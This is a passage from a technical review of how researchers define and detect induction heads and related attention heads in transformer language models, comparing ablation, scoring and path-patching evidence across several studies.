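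The score also depends on the text. Redwood found a lower score when they included every token than when they included only those where induction tends to help. The two heads probably do other things besides induction, and the 0.053 gap includes the effect of those other things.

The largest limitation is that these hypotheses stated only which positions and which earlier heads feed the induction heads' queries, keys and values. Scrubbing left the computation inside each head untouched. A score of 89% is therefore good evidence about where the information comes from, but it doesn't test whether the QK circuit compares tokens for identity, which the eigenvalue test on the weights was meant to check.

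### Clamping the circuit during training

Redwood's study covered one finished model. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a task that only induction could solve, so they could also intervene during training. Each input contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to produce the label that had followed that character, so the correct answer for A 0 B 1 A was 0. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could not memorize them. The model had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, and it reached 99.99% accuracy.

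All eight second-layer heads showed some induction-like attention. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by a point or two, and removing any other single head left accuracy almost unchanged. The strongest head could solve 98% of the puzzles with the other seven switched off, and the other seven could do about as well without it. Singh and colleagues warned that removing heads one at a time can wrongly suggest that a head has no part in a function. A definition that admitted only heads whose removal hurts the model's performance would exclude most of the induction heads in this model.

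The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads were also redundant. Singh and colleagues identified three previous-token heads in the first layer from their attention patterns, then traced the connections by keeping only one head active in each layer at a time. One previous-token head could drive three of the strongest induction heads, another could drive two, and the last could drive one. The best pair reached 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels in the input. So an induction head does not necessarily depend on a single previous-token head.

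The other first-layer heads also had a function. Singh and colleagues switched off groups of first-layer heads and restored either the second layer's attention patterns or its value vectors to what they were in the intact model.

| First-layer heads switched off | Accuracy with attention patterns restored | Accuracy with values restored |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
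| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads affected where the induction heads attend, as the two-head account predicts. The other five heads affected what the induction heads copy. This is V-composition, which Elhage and colleagues had found little of in their two-layer model. The composition score computed from the weights detected the main links in Singh and colleagues' model, but it was much noisier than these ablations.

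Their other experiments used clamping, which fixes part of the computation at its ideal value from the start of training and lets the rest learn. Induction heads usually appear suddenly, after a long plateau in the loss. Clamping one first-layer head to attend perfectly to the previous token barely changed this pattern. Supplying the whole output of the previous-token head made the jump much sharper and earlier, at about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000. When they gave an induction head perfect attention, so that it only had to learn to copy, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell smoothly.

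Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts have to develop together: moving the previous token forward, matching queries to keys, and copying the label to the output. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two. Adding characters to the data slowed the matching, and adding labels slowed the copying. The copying half of the definition is therefore difficult in its own right, since a head can attend to the right place before it has learned to do anything useful there.

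In one clamping run, Singh and colleagues forced a head to attend only to the wrong label, and the network learned to solve the same task by copying both labels from the input and then subtracting the wrong one. They sometimes saw this arrangement arise without clamping when there were only two possible labels. A test that measures attention to the correct token would give such a head the lowest possible score.

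### Room for the copied token

The usual account also doesn't explain how the information fits into the model's limited dimensions. After the sequence A B, the residual stream at B's position has to hold both B and a copy of A, and the induction head then has to carry B to the end of the text. This should work for any pair of tokens, but GPT-2 small has only 768 dimensions in its residual stream and 64 in each head, and one much-studied two-layer attention-only model has 256 and 32.

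The previous-token head could, for example, write a compressed copy of A into dimensions that B doesn't use. A rough copy is enough because the induction head only has to find a match, and some blurring would even help it match similar tokens. B has to be copied more precisely, because the information that reaches the end of the text must distinguish it from about 50,000 other tokens.

Alternatively, the previous-token head could subtract A, leaving B − A at B's position. The induction head could then both match on that vector and copy it. The last position already holds A, so adding B − A gives B. This saves space, but A won't cancel unless both moves leave it nearly undistorted.

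Tests on the smaller model partly supported compression but fit neither scheme well. Each input had random tokens, then A B, then more random tokens, then A again. The tests measured how much the odds of B rose compared with a shuffled version of the same text. Induction worked for almost all of the 10,000 tokens tested, but much better for some than for others. The spread was similar whether a token was used as A or as B. If the model stored A and B in separate dimensions, the spread should have been larger for B, because B is the one that needs precision.

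Induction also raised the odds of tokens whose unembedding vectors are close to B's, by roughly half as much as for B. Compression would explain some of this, but not why the effect dropped sharply from B to its nearest neighbor and then only slightly from the nearest neighbor to the fifteenth.

Copying is possible with few dimensions, but it is imprecise. If 50,000 tokens were spaced equally around a circle in two dimensions, each would still have a larger dot product with itself than with any other token. The difference would be less than one part in 100 million, though, so even slight noise would hide it. A copying circuit with 32 or 64 dimensions has far more room, but it can still give the wrong token the highest score, and several heads may need to copy at once to determine the prediction.

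### Induction around a masked token

Some newer language models don't write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Induction can't work quite as it does in left-to-right models, because the token at the position being predicted is hidden, so there is no current token to build a query from.

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained attention-only models of both kinds with one to three layers and tested them on sequences of random tokens repeated once. They scored each model by how much the repetition raised the log-probability of the right token, in nats (natural-log units). One-layer models of either kind scored near zero, while the two- and three-layer models learned induction abruptly. The diffusion models copied from later text as well as earlier text.

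To locate the circuit, Catruna and Radoi replaced each first-layer head's output with its average on unrepeated text. In each of the six diffusion models they analyzed, one previous-token head and one next-token head stood out. Removing either lowered the score by 1.6 to 3.3 nats, from totals of 3.5 to 4.9. Four or five heads in the next layer put 25% to 70% of their attention on the token to be copied, compared with about 3% for the next-highest head.

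They also tested prompts in which the left and right neighbors support different answers. If a prompt contains X A Q and J B Y, then in X [mask] Y the left neighbor supports A and the right neighbor supports B. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction toward B, and removing the next-token head shifted it toward A.

The weight analysis matched the ablation results on where the heads attend. Catruna and Radoi split each induction head's attention score into terms by which earlier components supplied the query and the key. The largest term, at 2.7 to 8.3, was always the one in which the same type of neighbor head supplied both, and no other term reached 2.4. In left-to-right models, the current token's embedding can supply the query, so the composition is mainly into the keys. Here it has to be into both queries and keys,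 so a definition of induction heads based on K-composition alone would describe only half of this circuit.

The evidence on copying is weaker. For one representative head, the table from attended tokens to logits looked diagonal on a random sample of 26 tokens, which suggests a copying circuit. Over the full vocabulary, though, only about one token in five raised its own logit more than any other token's. That is still thousands of times better than chance, and a head that has 32 dimensions and shares the copying with other heads may not need to do better.

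These models also used more context than one neighbor on each side. Catruna and Radoi varied how many tokens around the mask matched the earlier copy. The score was 0.03 nats with no matching neighbors, 2.28 with one on each side and 4.29 with two, and more neighbors added little. Because they controlled the length of the match directly, this is clearer evidence for matching on longer prefixes than the scrubbing results are, although it comes from a different kind of model. Their analysis of the weights also required models without the rescaling before each layer, which scored somewhat lower at two layers (3.67 nats instead of 4.13).

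### From attention to prediction

Researchers usually find induction heads in larger models with the prefix-matching score, which measures only attention on repeated random tokens. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) call this score "observational" and also test whether the heads they found affect the model's output.

One study looked for the training text that gives rise to a head. It applied influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more, to a single head's weights. It then retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters with up to 10% of the training samples removed or repeated. Repeating the high-influence samples made induction heads form earlier, and removing them delayed or weakened the heads. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect. The most influential samples were full of repetition,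 such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters.

For the added test, Chen and colleagues built prompts that contained a random pattern A B C and, after a gap, A B again. They set one head's output to zero and measured how far the logit of C fell. In Pythia-14M, this drop grew during training over the same interval as the prefix-matching score, and their changes to the training data moved both measures in the same direction. So, at least for the head they tracked, the attention pattern was a good indicator of whether the head helped the prediction. The drop includes the effects of later layers that use the head's output, so it doesn't show that the head raises the logit of C directly. It also doesn't show how the head found C.

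Another comparison bears on whether attention is enough to define induction heads. They ranked training samples by how much each promoted matching attention, and separately by how much each promoted the head's direct contribution to the copied token's logit. Adding samples from the attention ranking affected induction heads less than adding samples from the logit ranking. Matching and copying are evidently separate things to learn in these models too, as Singh and colleagues found in their puzzle.

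A head's type could also change. When Chen and colleagues altered the training data for Pythia-14M, heads that began as induction heads remained so, and their scores changed by at most about 0.1. In Pythia-160M, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger. Chen and colleagues suggest that roles may move between heads in larger models, but leave the details open.

### Models in which researchers have verified the mechanism

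The interventions that traced the link from a previous-token head to an induction head all used attention-only models with two or three layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes the two heads as sufficient for induction in the small two-layer model. The results above don't quite support this, since the two-head account recovered 35% of the loss in Redwood's model, and the best pair in Singh and colleagues' model reached 90% only with value vectors taken from the intact network.

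Pythia-14M, which has six layers and MLPs, is closer to an ordinary language model. Chen and colleagues showed that an induction head affects its output, but they did not cut the head's connection to a previous-token head. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues reported signs of a position-shifting mechanism, so the link to a previous-token head can't be assumed. For the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues examined only which training samples most influenced induction heads, which does not test how the heads work.

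## Definitions by score on repeated random tokens

Researchers have traced the link from a previous-token head to an induction head only in small models. In larger models, they usually identify induction heads by the prefix-matching score, measured on repeated random tokens. Olsson and colleagues introduced this score because they wanted one test for 34 models of up to 13 billion parameters, which they examined at many points during training. Their earlier definition was too vague for that, and weights are hard to interpret in models with MLPs.

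A narrow behavioral definition also avoided circularity. Olsson and colleagues wanted to argue that induction heads account for most in-context learning and that those in small models work by the two-head mechanism. Including either claim in the definition would have made that claim true by definition.

### The two scores

The definition requires a head both to attend to the right token (prefix matching) and to raise that token's logit (copying). Olsson and colleagues score each condition separately, averaging over 10 sequences.

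1. Draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and least common ones.
2. Repeat the sequence four times and put a start token in front.
3. Run the model and record the head's attention weights.
4. Average the weights that fall on the matching positions in earlier repeats.

The copying score uses a different input.

1. Draw 25 random tokens in the same way, but don't repeat them.
2. Take what the head moves from each position, weighted by its attention, and convert it into effects on the logits.
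3. Subtract the mean effect and set negative values to zero, so that only increases count.
4. Divide the increase for the attended token by the increase for all the tokens in the sample.
5. Rescale the result to run from −1 (the head raises only other tokens) to 1 (it raises only the attended token).

Both recipes leave some details open. With four repeats, a token in the last repeat has three earlier copies, and Olsson and colleagues don't specify whether to add up the attention on all three matches before averaging. If every match counts as a separate entry, a perfect induction head scores only 0.5, because at most 75 units of attention are spread over 150 entries. For the copying score, they give the range of the ratio in step 4 as 0 to 0.5, although a simple share would range from 0 to 1.

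The definition also requires copying on repeated tokens, but the copying score uses tokens that don't repeat, so an induction head has no earlier match to attend to. It can't attend to a start token either, because Olsson and colleagues left that token out of the copying test by mistake. The score therefore measures what the OV circuit does with whatever the head attends to. That is a sensible proxy, since the OV circuit works separately from the QK circuit, but it doesn't directly test the definition's condition.

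In small attention-only models, both scores correlated well with the eigenvalue measures computed from the weights, but Olsson and colleagues did not check this in the large models. They set no cutoff because the scores form a continuum, though they saw a clear subset of heads far above chance. The scores were more sharply divided in small models than in large ones. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports an extreme case, a two-layer model with nine heads per layer trained on a synthetic copying task. Every head had a negligible score at step 120, and by step 200 the first layer consisted of previous-token heads and the second of induction heads.

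Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how well the matching rule describes a head's attention, in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their work. He replaced an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with an idealized version that attended only to the start token and to exact single-token matches. This recovered about 65% of the increase in loss that removing the head would cause. Adding two-token matches to the rule recovered another 10%. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with an idealized version recovered 99%, so a simple attention rule describes that head almost completely but the induction head only roughly.

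### Which token the head attends to

Olsson and colleagues give several inconsistent descriptions of the matching position. The table applies each one to the second B in A B C A B C, where an induction head should attend to the first C.

| Where the wording appears | Wording | Token it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | "tokens preceded by the present token" | First C |
| Definition, first sentence | "previous tokens that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens" | First A |
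| Definition, second sentence | "the token which induction would suggest comes next" | First C |
| Appendix, scoring recipe | "tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats" | First A |
| Appendix, comment on the scores | "previous instances of the present token" | First B |

Some of the confusion came from a September 2022 correction. According to the change log, the definition originally referred to tokens "preceded by the current token" in two places, and Olsson and colleagues changed this wording because they considered it an error. The original wording was right, since B precedes C.

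They almost certainly measured attention to the first C, because their score agreed with a weight-based measure that detects keys carrying the identity of the previous token, and only the key at C carries B in that way. Tom Lieberum read the criterion the same way in another replication published with theirs. He gave models the opening paragraph of Harry Potter twice. In GPT-2 XL, head 20 of layer 21 attended from almost every token in the second copy to the token after its counterpart in the first.

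Still, following only the written procedure would identify different heads. A head that attends from the second B to the first A attends to the token before the match, and one that attends from the second B to the first B is a duplicate-token head.

Most later researchers describe the position correctly. Wang and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues both say the head attends from the last A to B. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) renames the "prefix-matching score" the "next-token matching score", which is harder to misread. It also introduces a score for heads that attend further ahead. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", some heads attend to "window" and others to "ane". Random tokens don't form words, so the standard test isn't designed to find heads that attend to the end of a word.

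The label for attention to the earlier copy itself is less settled. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) scores it separately and calls it "anti-induction", reasoning that such a head retrieves information about the token to the left. Wang and colleagues would call this a duplicate-token head. "Anti-induction" could also suggest a different kind of head, one that finds the right token and then lowers its logit. Olsson and colleagues call that an "anti-copying prefix-search" head.

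### Four heads on A B C A B C

Four hypothetical heads show how much the choice of rule matters. A start token comes before the six tokens. Each head puts 0.8 of its attention on one chosen position and 0.2 on the start token, which contributes nothing to the head's output. At full attention, a copying OV circuit adds 2 to the logit of the attended token and subtracts 1 from each of the other two. A suppressing circuit does the reverse. The scores below are averages over the second A, where the correct next token is B, and the second B, where it is C.

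| Head | Attends from second A to | Attends from second B to | Prefix-matching score | Copying score | Added to the correct token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match and copy | First B | First C | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Match and suppress | First B | First C | 0.8 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Copy without matching | First C | Second A | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Attend to the duplicate | First A | First B | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |

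At the second A, the first head's attention to B is 0.8, so it adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the logit of B and −0.8 to the logits of A and C. After the negative values are set to zero, B's share of the total increase is 1. Rescaling the share from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 gives a copying score of 1. For the suppressing head, the signs flip, so the increases go to A and C, B's share is 0, and the copying score is −1.

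Three of the four heads have the same copying score because the score does not depend on whether the head attended to the right place. Measuring the effect on the correct next token separates the first head from the rest.

| Rule | Heads that pass |
|---|---|
| High prefix-matching score | Match and copy; match and suppress |
| High copying score | Match and copy; copy without matching; attend to the duplicate |
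| Both scores high | Match and copy |
| Raises the logit of the correct next token | Match and copy |
| Attends to the earlier copy of the current token | Attend to the duplicate |
| Attends to the token before the earlier copy | None |

The last rule follows the appendix recipe literally. All four heads score 0.1 on it, and only because they put some of their attention on the start token, which comes just before the first A.

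Requiring both scores and requiring an increase in the correct logit give the same answer here but can give different answers in real models. A head can attend to another position that holds information about B and still raise B's logit. Olsson and colleagues summarize their definition as any head that makes B more likely after A B … A on random tokens, without specifying where it attends. When Wang and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-2 small, most of the name-mover heads also wrote in the direction of the correct next token. The two heads they labeled induction heads were in the top five for attention but only in the top 20 for their effect on the next token.

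Match-and-suppress heads also exist in real models. Olsson and colleagues found a small number in their models with more than 16 layers, and said they were not induction heads. GPT-2 small has copy-suppression heads, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as lowering the logit of a token in the context when the model is already confidently predicting it. Repeated random tokens could easily trigger this, because earlier induction heads make the model confident about B. A suppression head would then attend to B and get a high prefix-matching score.

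In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, heads with high prefix-matching scores usually had positive copying scores too, so a rule based on attention alone classifies most heads correctly. They used such a rule to plot induction heads forming during training. But the rule wrongly includes heads that attend like induction heads but make the attended token less likely.

### Ready-made detectors

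TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of language models, provides detectors for previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. All three use only attention. The code, in *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026), builds the duplicate-token pattern as a grid with a row for each token and a 1 in the column of each earlier identical token. Moving every 1 one column to the right, to the token after the earlier copy, gives the induction pattern.

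By default, a head's score is the share of its total attention that lands on the 1s, which differs from the average over the repeated half of the sequence. Suppose a perfect induction head reads a start token followed by A B C A B C. It attends to the start token during the first four tokens, which have no earlier match, and puts all its attention on the correct token during the last three. Averaging over the second copy gives 1, but the detector gives 3/7, or 0.43, because the total includes the rows without a match.

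The documentation, *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, describes an option to leave out attention to the start token. With that option, the same head scores 3/3 = 1. But in the April 2026 version of the code, the option has no effect when a user passes a list of texts to a named detector, because the function scores each text with the default settings. A researcher could therefore get 0.43 or 1 for the same head, depending on how they called the function. This matters mainly when comparing a score with a cutoff from another study, and much less when ranking heads by one fixed procedure.

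### Where researchers draw the line

Most recent studies score attention alone. The formula that Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, used is typical. For a sequence of *N* tokens and one repeat,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} a_{N+j-1,\,j}$$

Here *j* runs from the second token of the first copy to its last, and position *N* + *j* − 1 in the second copy repeats the token just before *j*. They use common tokens and set *N* to 1,000, while many other studies set it to 50.

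The length of the test sequence can change whether a head passes a fixed cutoff. Suppose a head gives the matching token an attention score of 6 before the softmax and every other token a score of 0. Since e⁶ is about 403, the match gets 403/(403 + 99) = 0.80 of the attention when the head can attend to 100 tokens, but only 403/(403 + 1,999) = 0.17 when it can attend to 2,000. With a cutoff of 0.3, the head would count as an induction head on the short test but not on the long one.

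*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses the same cutoff of 0.3 and counts heads at several sequence lengths. It compares ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models with models that have an extra component for copying from the context. The latter were better at continuing repeated random sequences but had far fewer heads above the cutoff. The number of induction heads in a model is therefore a poor guide to how well it copies, at least when another component can do the copying.

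Other rules combine score cutoffs with the shape of the ranking. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the heads by score and finds the elbow, the rank at which the curve bends most sharply. It keeps the heads up to the elbow, except those that score 0.1 or less, and also keeps every head above 0.3. If the elbow is at rank 12 but only nine heads score above 0.1, it keeps nine. If the elbow is at rank 3 but four heads score above 0.3, it keeps four.

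*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports scores for SpiritLM, which handles both text and speech, on random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture of the two. High-scoring heads were distributed similarly in all three cases, but the strength of the scores varied, so a fixed cutoff might select different heads for each type of input. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) avoids cutoffs by taking the top *k* heads. It then blocks their attention to the speech and compares the rise in transcription errors with the rise from blocking random heads. The random heads come from the same layers because heads in some layers could be more important for reasons unrelated to induction.

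Ranking heads by score always produces a top ten, even in one-layer models, which Olsson and colleagues found never form induction heads. Percentile cutoffs have the same problem. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study of why language models give in to users' mistaken opinions, reduced it by requiring heads to be above the 95th percentile on both attention and copying.

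Their copying score measures the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token in the repeated sequence, relative to its effects on 512 random tokens that don't appear there. This corresponds to the last column of the four-head table, so a head would not score higher for copying the wrong token. Seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed both tests. Each cutoff selects the top 5%, or about 51 heads, so roughly 44 heads passed the attention test but not the copying test. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both by chance, so seven is more than expected but still a small number to be confident about.

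Chen, Ying and colleagues found ten "opinion heads" that carry a user's stated opinion. They used the classification to check whether these were just induction heads copying the opinion's words. None of the ten passed both tests, and all had copying scores near zero. The near-zero scores are more convincing because they don't depend on a cutoff. The heads also responded when the user described an answer without using any of its words.

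| Study | Test sequence | Rule | Copying required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 tokens, twice | Ranked by attention, with the top 1 to 300 removed | No |
| *Copy-Paste Language Models* | Random tokens at several lengths, twice | Attention score above 0.3 | No |
| *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* | 50 tokens, twice | Elbow of the ranking, adjusted at 0.1 and 0.3 | No |
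| *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* | 50 tokens, twice, 40 sequences | Top *k* by attention | No |
| Chen, Ying and colleagues | 50 tokens, twice, 30 sequences | Top 5% on both scores | Yes |

Absolute scores need careful interpretation. Bajaj and colleagues report mean scores of 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.50 for the instruction-tuned Mistral model and 0.26 for the Qwen one. If these means cover every head, as the description suggests, a cutoff of 0.3 would make the average head in Llama and Mistral an induction head. That is hard to believe, because attention could go to as many as 2,000 tokens and heads in the first layer can't do induction.

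Their ablations are more informative because they depend only on the ranking. They gave each model 500 random words followed by a repeat of one of them, and measured the probability the model gave to the word that had originally come next. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, this was 0.0042 after they removed the top-ranked head and 0.0002 after they removed the top 100. In Mistral, it fell from 0.043 to 0.014. Removing random heads from outside the top 300 raised the probability in most models. The ranking therefore identifies heads that matter for this kind of recall, but not every head on the list necessarily does. Llama gave the next word little extra probability even with all its heads intact, and removing heads barely changed that.

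The decline was also uneven. The probability in Mistral was 0.024 with 20 heads removed but 0.033 with 40 removed. These numbers provide no cutoff between induction heads and other heads.

### Heads that choose among several matches

The heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B that attend most strongly to different matches form a cluster in layer 15. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found them by taking one head with a typical induction pattern and looking for others with similar attention patterns. This is another definition based only on attention, with a single head as the standard.

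When a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* was repeated seven times, head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition and head 6 to the first, while head 4 spread its attention roughly equally over all of them. Head 7 did much the same as head 4, but also attended to the tokens around each match.

These heads' scores depend on which earlier copies the test counts. Head 6 would score close to zero if only the latest copy counted, and so would head 1 if only the first did. The TransformerLens detector puts a 1 on every match, so it would count both heads' attention in full. Its alternative measure, which sums the absolute differences between the head's attention and the pattern, doesn't separate them either. If a row of the attention matrix has *k* matches that receive a total attention of *m*, the differences sum to *k* + 1 − 2*m* however the head divides *m* among the matches. To tell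 the heads apart, a researcher has to supply a custom pattern, such as one with a 1 only on the latest match.

When the same phrase repeats, these preferences make little difference to the prediction, because every match is followed by the same word. They matter when the matches are followed by different words, so Saanum and Schulz scrambled the word order of the third repetition, and heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In another test, they made three scrambled versions of the phrase and showed each one three times in random order. The versions contained the same tokens, so a head that matched only the current token would attend equally to all of them. Most heads instead attended more to matches from the current version, though head 7 did so only after the first three phrases.

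Saanum and Schulz suggest that head 7 may be learning within the prompt, perhaps from a signal about prediction errors. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that the heads match on more than one token, as induction heads in smaller models do. Two consecutive tokens would often identify the version. The late start is partly unavoidable, since a version has no earlier copy to attend to until it appears a second time. The experiments used one phrase in one model and recorded only attention, so they can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the heads copy what they attend to.

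## Definitions by a head's part in one task

Scores on random tokens measure what a head does when repetition is the only clue. Wang and colleagues instead named heads for what each contributes when GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. Later researchers have reused these labels, as Yamagiwa and colleagues did in their benchmark of connection scores. But the evidence for the labels differs from class to class, and some labels change when researchers score the heads another way.

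### The task and path patching

In the running example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the missing word is "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task by collecting the names, dropping any that occur twice, and outputting the one left. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

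They paired each sentence with a version containing three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats, so there is no right answer. Replacing a head's output with its output on this version removes whatever the head contributed to choosing between the names.

If the logit difference then falls, the head matters, but the fall doesn't show how it affects the output. A head in layer 3 might change what a head in layer 8 does, which might change what a head in layer 9 copies to the output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate one link in such a chain. It measures a sender head's effect on a receiver, which is either the logits or the queries, keys or values of particular later heads.

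1. Run the model on both sentences and save every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the sender its output from the three-name sentence and holding every other head at its original output.
3. Save what the receiver computes in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver, which takes its saved value. Measure how far the logit difference moves.

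Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route that passes through them. The MLPs still recompute their outputs, so a "direct" effect includes changes passed on by the MLPs between the sender and the receiver.

### Three tests for name-mover heads

With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero), 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

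This shows that the three helpful heads push the model to favor "Mary" over "John". A head could do that by raising the score of "Mary" or by lowering the score of "John", and it could do so without reading either name from the sentence. Wang and colleagues hypothesized more specifically that the heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to. They tested each half of this hypothesis separately.

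From the final position, the heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary". Over 500 sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

For copying, they used the OV circuit on its own. They took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP, passed it through the head's OV matrix as if the head had put all its attention there, and checked whether the same name came out near the top of the logits:

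$$z_n = \mathrm{LN}\left(r_n W_{OV}\right) W_U, \qquad \text{copy score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,n \in \text{top 5 of } z_n\right]$$

Here $r_n$ is the residual stream at name *n*, LN is the model's final rescaling step, and *N* is 1,000. All three heads scored above 95%, and the average head scored below 20%.

| Evidence | Result for 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | Heads that could pass on this evidence alone |
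|---|---|---|
| Effect on the logit difference (role) | Largest drops when patched | Any head that raises "Mary" or lowers "John", by whatever means |
| Attention to the name (behavior) | 0.59 on "Mary" on average | Any head that attends to "Mary", including 10.7 and 11.10 |
| Copy score (mechanism) | Above 95% | Any head whose OV circuit can copy names, wherever the head attends |

The name-mover class therefore combines all three kinds of definition. Its mechanistic part, the copy score, assumes perfect attention, so it tests the OV circuit but not the QK circuit, and it tests only names. A head that copied only names would get a perfect copy score but could fail the eigenvalue test, which covers the whole vocabulary.

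The copy score alone is a weak filter. With random logits, a name would rank in the top five of about 50,000 tokens about once in 10,000 tries, so an average anywhere near 20% would mean that many heads can copy names to some degree. This fits Elhelo and Geva's finding that the weights of 25 additional heads in GPT-2 small perform similar operations.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name-mover heads. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, their copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for the average head. It is unclear why a model would learn heads that lower the logit of the right answer, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they reduce the model's confidence, since a confident wrong prediction greatly increases the loss during training.

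### Working back from the name movers

The name movers' values seem to carry only the name itself, and "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at the name movers' query at the final position to find what directs their attention to "Mary". Patching the paths into this query picked out heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called these four the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

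The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Their outputs could steer the name movers away from a particular name or a particular position. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some of these sentences had different names in the same positions, and others had "Mary" and the first "John" swapped. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

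| Information about the repeated name | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John". Reversing the name signal alone roughly halves the preference for "Mary". Wang and colleagues summarize the table as 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal. Each signal is 1 if original and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if the name is random. All six measured values lie above the formula's predictions, by 0.28 on average. Adding a constant of 0.28 cuts the average error to about 0.10 and leaves the position signal's weight more than twice the name signal's.

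The position signal appears to be relative. Adding words to the start of the sentence while keeping the two "Johns" the same distance apart barely changed the logit difference, from 3.56 to 3.57.

The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Patching from heads at the second "John" into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" back to the first, so they were labeled duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the token after the first "John". An induction head would attend there, so they were labeled induction heads.

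Patching experiments confirmed that these four heads supply the position signal. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with altered positions lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

These are the two heads mentioned earlier that match like induction heads but are used to point to the first "John". Copying "went" after the second "John" would predict the wrong word, because the next word is "gave".

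Wang and colleagues also tested how the induction heads find "went". Patching into their keys at that position identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which mostly attend to the previous token. Patching into their queries at the second "John" had no significant effect. For these induction heads on these sentences, the evidence favors the two-head circuit over the position-shifting mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2. It also extends the tests of that circuit from attention-only models to a 12-layer model with MLPs. But Wang and colleagues measured the model's choice between two names, so the experiment doesn't show how the induction heads behave when they copy.

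The evidence behind the seven classes is uneven:

| Class | Heads | Receiver on which patching showed an effect | Attention | Test of the head's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Logits | From the end to "Mary" | Copy score |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Logits | From the end to names | Copy score, sign reversed |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Name movers' queries | From the end to the second "John" | None |
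| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | S-inhibition heads' values (keys for 0.10) | From the second "John" to the first | None |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | S-inhibition heads' values (keys for 5.8 and 5.9) | From the second "John" to "went" | None |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Induction heads' keys | To the previous token | None |
| Backup name-mover | Eight heads | Logits, with the name movers removed | Varies | None |

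Wang and colleagues acknowledged the gaps in the last column. They wrote that fully validating the duplicate-token heads would require checking that the QK matrix detects identical tokens and that the OV matrix copies position information. Validating the induction heads would require repeating the weight analysis that Elhage and colleagues had done on smaller models. Wang and colleagues left out these checks for lack of time.

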